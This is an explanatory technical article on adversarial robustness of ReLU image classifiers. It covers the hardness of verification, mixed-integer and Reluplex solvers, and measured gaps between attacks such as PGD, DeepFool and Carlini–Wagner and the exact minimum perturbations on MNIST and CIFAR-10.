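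*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) extends the result to attacks, showing that deciding whether a ReLU network misclassifies any input within a given ℓ∞ distance is NP-complete. The same is true of the other ℓp norms with p above 0. Even approximating the smallest perturbation is NP-hard, according to *Towards adversarial robustness with 01 loss neural networks* (2020).

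These proofs cover the worst case, and trained networks may be easier. But having few inputs is not enough to make the problem easy. A ReLU network is linear within each of many regions, so one could solve the minimum-norm problem in every region and keep the smallest perturbation. With d inputs and h hidden layers of n neurons, the number of regions can grow like n^(hd). *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under a standard assumption, no algorithm for verifying networks can be much faster in the worst case than going through the regions. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that verification is NP-complete even for networks with one input and four neurons per layer, if they can be arbitrarily deep.

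### One ReLU as linear constraints

A mixed-integer program minimises a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Suppose the input a of a ReLU always lies between −L and U. Then z = max(0, a) is equivalent to

z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ Ub, z ≤ a + L(1 − b), where b is 0 or 1.

If b is 1, the second and fourth constraints make z equal to a, and the first makes z non-negative. If b is 0, the first and third make z zero, and the second requires a to be zero or negative. Katz and colleagues give an equivalent version with one large constant in place of L and U.

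Replacing the curved term in the two-dimensional example by a ReLU gives the margin

m(u, v) = 2 − u − v − 2z, with z = max(0, v − 0.5).

For the ℓ∞ norm, the program minimises t, with u and v both between −t and t and the margin at most zero. If b is 0, v can't exceed 0.5, so u must be at least 1.5 and the smallest t is 1.5. If b is 1, the margin condition becomes u + 3v ≥ 3, and the smallest t is 0.75, at (u, v) = (0.75, 0.75). The exact minimum is the smaller of the two, 0.75.

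A solver can also get a lower bound without trying both cases, by relaxing the problem so that b can take any value from 0 to 1. Suppose an attack has found the adversarial point (0, 1), at an ℓ∞ distance of 1. The solver then only has to search where u and v lie between −1 and 1, so L is 1.5 and U is 0.5. The relaxed problem has its minimum at (0.6, 0.6), so the true minimum distance lies between 0.6 and 1. With L and U set to 100, the lower bound would have been 0. A good attack therefore helps the solver by narrowing the search and tightening these constants.

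With n ReLUs there are up to 2ⁿ cases. The solver can discard a group of cases once the lower bound on their distance exceeds the smallest distance found so far. It also needs no b for a ReLU whose input can't change sign within the search region.

Reluplex is a satisfiability solver that determines whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance. A binary search over the distance then approximates the minimum. Reluplex extends the simplex method for linear programs by letting a candidate solution violate some ReLU constraints, repairing them one at a time, and splitting a ReLU into its two cases only when repeated repairs fail.

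### Which networks the solvers can handle

Katz and colleagues verified properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) reports results for networks with over 100,000 ReLUs. For one MNIST classifier and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, its solver found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the images and proved that none existed for the rest. However, the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the practical limit of such exact formulations at a few thousand ReLUs.

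The number of ReLUs alone is a poor guide to difficulty. At a small perturbation budget, many of their inputs probably can't change sign, so the solver can treat those ReLUs as linear. Finding the minimum is harder because the search has to extend to the decision boundary. When *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) posed the minimum-norm problem in ℓ1, only the smaller MNIST networks were manageable.

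The ℓ0 minimum is a whole number, so it is exactly ε + 1 if no change to ε pixels can fool the network but some change to ε + 1 pixels does. *FocusBranch* (2026) shows images for which it proves this. Its comparisons with other verifiers use budgets of 3, 4 and 6 pixels, well below the median of 16 pixels that σ-zero changed to fool a DDN-trained MNIST network.

### Measured gaps

*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) compared the Carlini–Wagner attack with Reluplex on MNIST. It used one network architecture with fewer than 100 hidden neurons, with both ordinary and adversarial training. For each of ten images and nine target classes per image, Reluplex started from the attack's result and searched for a smaller perturbation. The table covers only the cases in which Reluplex finished, and the last column gives the average of the improvements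 in individual cases.

| Training and norm | Finished | Carlini–Wagner | Exact minimum | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarial, ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Six cases are too few to draw conclusions about ℓ1 on the ordinary network. The ℓ∞ result for that network comes from an unrepresentative sample. The attack's average distance was 0.042 in the cases Reluplex finished and 0.063 over all 90, so Reluplex evidently finished mostly on inputs near the decision boundary.

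In some cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% shorter than the attack's perturbation. Carlini and colleagues traced these errors to local minima. Gradient descent found the true solution if its first step was a small one in that direction, but random first steps hardly helped. Carlini and colleagues also used the exact distances to confirm that adversarial training had worked. In the 35 ℓ∞ cases that finished on both networks, the training raised the average minimum from 0.039 to 0.165, although the minimum fell in seven of them.

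Marro and Lombardi made a much larger comparison in ℓ∞, with about 2,250 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained three small architectures per dataset in three ways, two of them adversarial, which gave 18 networks. They computed the exact distances with MIPVerify, a mixed-integer solver. The table shows how far each attack's average distance exceeded the exact one, using settings meant to favour accuracy over speed.

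| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 11.0% | 19.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 17.5% | 10.7% |
| Brendel–Bethge | 18.5% | 508.7% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 44.4% | 31.8% |
| Best of seven attacks | 4.1% | 2.2% |

The pool also includes BIM and uniform noise. DeepFool was the most accurate single attack on CIFAR-10 but among the less accurate on MNIST, so even on small networks the ranking depends on the dataset. Brendel–Bethge's very large error on CIFAR-10 is probably due to its settings, because a faster configuration with a learning rate a hundred times larger found perturbations only 51% longer than the minimum.

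An attack that is poor on average can still improve the pool. Leaving out Brendel–Bethge raised the pool's error on MNIST from 4.1% to 6.8%, and leaving out DeepFool raised it on CIFAR-10 from 2.2% to 4.0%. Extra computation made less difference. The whole experiment took about 45,000 core-hours, but a faster set of attacks that ran in eight hours on one desktop machine had similar errors, 4.7% on MNIST and 2.0% on CIFAR-10.

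These averages exclude images for which MIPVerify did not prove its answer optimal. Those were 12% of the images on MNIST and 16% on CIFAR-10, but 44% on one ordinary CIFAR-10 network. If images that are hard for the solver are also hard for the attacks, the true gaps are larger than those in the table.

### A bound that holds near the boundary

Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, bound the error of a simple ℓ2 estimate. From the input, they follow the gradient of the margin in a straight line until they reach the boundary, and call the length of this line t. Since t leads to a boundary point, it can't be shorter than the true distance d. They prove that every input closer to the boundary than some radius σ satisfies

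d ≤ t ≤ 2 cos(α) · d,

for any angle α between 0 and 45 degrees. The angle limits how far the gradient at the input may turn away from the gradient at the nearest boundary point. A larger α gives a better factor, but the proof then requires a flatter boundary.

The theorem assumes that the margin is infinitely differentiable, the boundary is bounded, and the gradient is never zero on the boundary. Let κ be the smallest gradient norm near the boundary divided by the largest second derivative there. Then the radius σ is at least κ times the smaller of (1 − cos α)/2 and 2 cos(2α). This lower bound is largest when α is about 43 degrees, where it equals 0.135κ and the factor 2 cos(α) is 1.461.

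In the original two-dimensional example, with margin 2 − u − v − v², the gradient has length at least 1 and the largest second derivative is 2, so κ is 0.5 and σ is at least 0.067. The parabola is unbounded, but Brau and colleagues allow changes to the function far from the inputs of interest. From the point (0.3, 0.85), the line along the gradient reaches the boundary at a distance t of 0.044. Since d can't exceed t, the point lies within the radius of 0.067 and the theorem applies. It guarantees that d is at least 0.044/1.461, or 0.030, so no perturbation shorter than that can be adversarial.

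The original point is 0.945 from the boundary, about 14 times the guaranteed radius, so the theorem gives no guarantee there. The estimate of 1.035 is still fairly good.

The theorem is hard to apply to practical networks. ReLU networks have kinks, so Brau and colleagues treat them as approximations of a smooth function. But a smooth function that closely follows a kink has a very large second derivative. Rounding a single ReLU over a width of 0.001 gives a second derivative of about 1,000. If the gradient has length 1, the guaranteed radius then shrinks to 0.000135. Brau and colleagues also acknowledge that the derivative bounds are hard to obtain for general networks.

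They therefore estimated σ from test images on four networks. For the factor 1.461, the estimates were 0.59 on MNIST, 0.08 on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), 0.13 on CIFAR-10 and 0.58 on traffic signs. All are less than half the average distance to the boundary. An estimated radius is also not guaranteed to hold. When they ran DDN, DeepFool, PGD and the fast gradient method with budgets of t/1.461, the attacks fooled the Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, each on one image that should have been safe.

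### From small networks to large ones

The causes of error should carry over to large networks better than the sizes of the gaps. Gradient descent will still get stuck in local minima, and attacks with different weaknesses will still complement each other. But there is direct evidence that DeepFool's gap grows. It was 6% on Marro and Lombardi's CIFAR-10 networks. On a 32-layer residual network for the same dataset, Brau and colleagues measured an average ℓ2 distance of 0.72 for DeepFool and 0.49 for a slow penalty attack. The penalty attack's result is an upper bound on the true minimum, so DeepFool's average distance was at least 47% above that minimum. Part of the increase may come from the two studies using different norms, but DeepFool's perturbations are also much farther from perpendicular to the boundary on large networks than on LeNet.

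Depth is a likelier cause of that increase than the number of inputs, which was the same in both studies because both used CIFAR-10 images. Marro and Lombardi's networks have between 100 and 1,800 ReLUs in one or two hidden layers. With one hidden layer, each ReLU's kink lies on a single hyperplane through the whole input space. Later layers can bend these kinks and create many more linear regions, so the gradient at the original input is less informative about the boundary farther away. The number of ReLUs alone doesn't predict the gap. The pool was 1.6% too long on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 1,800 ReLUs and 4.5% too long on an ordinary MNIST network with 288.

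The gap also depends on how the network was trained. For all six of Marro and Lombardi's architectures, the pool's gap was larger after standard adversarial training than after ordinary training, and on one MNIST architecture it rose from 4.5% to 8.8%. Evaluators mostly attack adversarially trained networks, where the gaps are probably larger than those measured on ordinary ones.

The exact comparisons by Carlini and colleagues and by Marro and Lombardi cover only ℓ1 and ℓ∞, whose balls have flat sides and so fit into a linear program. They leave out ℓ2, whose ball needs a quadratic constraint, so they do not show how close DDN or SuperDeepFool comes to the true ℓ2 minimum. They also leave out FMN and FAB, but both could be tested directly in ℓ∞ against the exact distances that Marro and Lombardi published as the UG100 dataset.

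### When several attacks agree

Agreement can be misleading even with one input and one ReLU. Let the original input be u = 0 and the margin be

m(u) = 1 − u − 10 · max(0, −u − 0.35).

The margin falls to the right of the original input and reaches zero at u = 1. DeepFool gets there in one step, and DDN, FMN and Carlini–Wagner also move right and settle near 1. The margin is also zero at u = −0.5, but to the left it first rises to 1.35 and then drops steeply, so no attack that follows the gradient from the original input will go that way. These attacks would therefore all find a distance of about 1, twice the true minimum of 0.5.

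Restarting from random points would solve this example, since half of all directions lead left. In an image with thousands of pixels, very few directions may lead to the nearer boundary, which would explain why random first steps hardly helped Carlini and colleagues. They also found that when the attack did badly for one target class, it often did badly for others on the same image. Agreement between restarts or targets is therefore weaker evidence that the attack has found the minimum than it would be if the runs failed independently.

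Agreement between attacks makes a programming error or a bad setting in one of them less likely. A comparison with DeepFool would have exposed Brendel–Bethge's failure on CIFAR-10 without any exact solver. Agreement is stronger evidence when the attacks start from different places or use different information. Brendel–Bethge, for example, starts from a misclassified image, and Square uses no gradients. But only a lower bound can limit the remaining error. In the earlier ReLU example, the relaxed bound of 0.6 means that a perturbation of norm 0.75 would be at most 25% longer than the minimum, even if the solver never finished.
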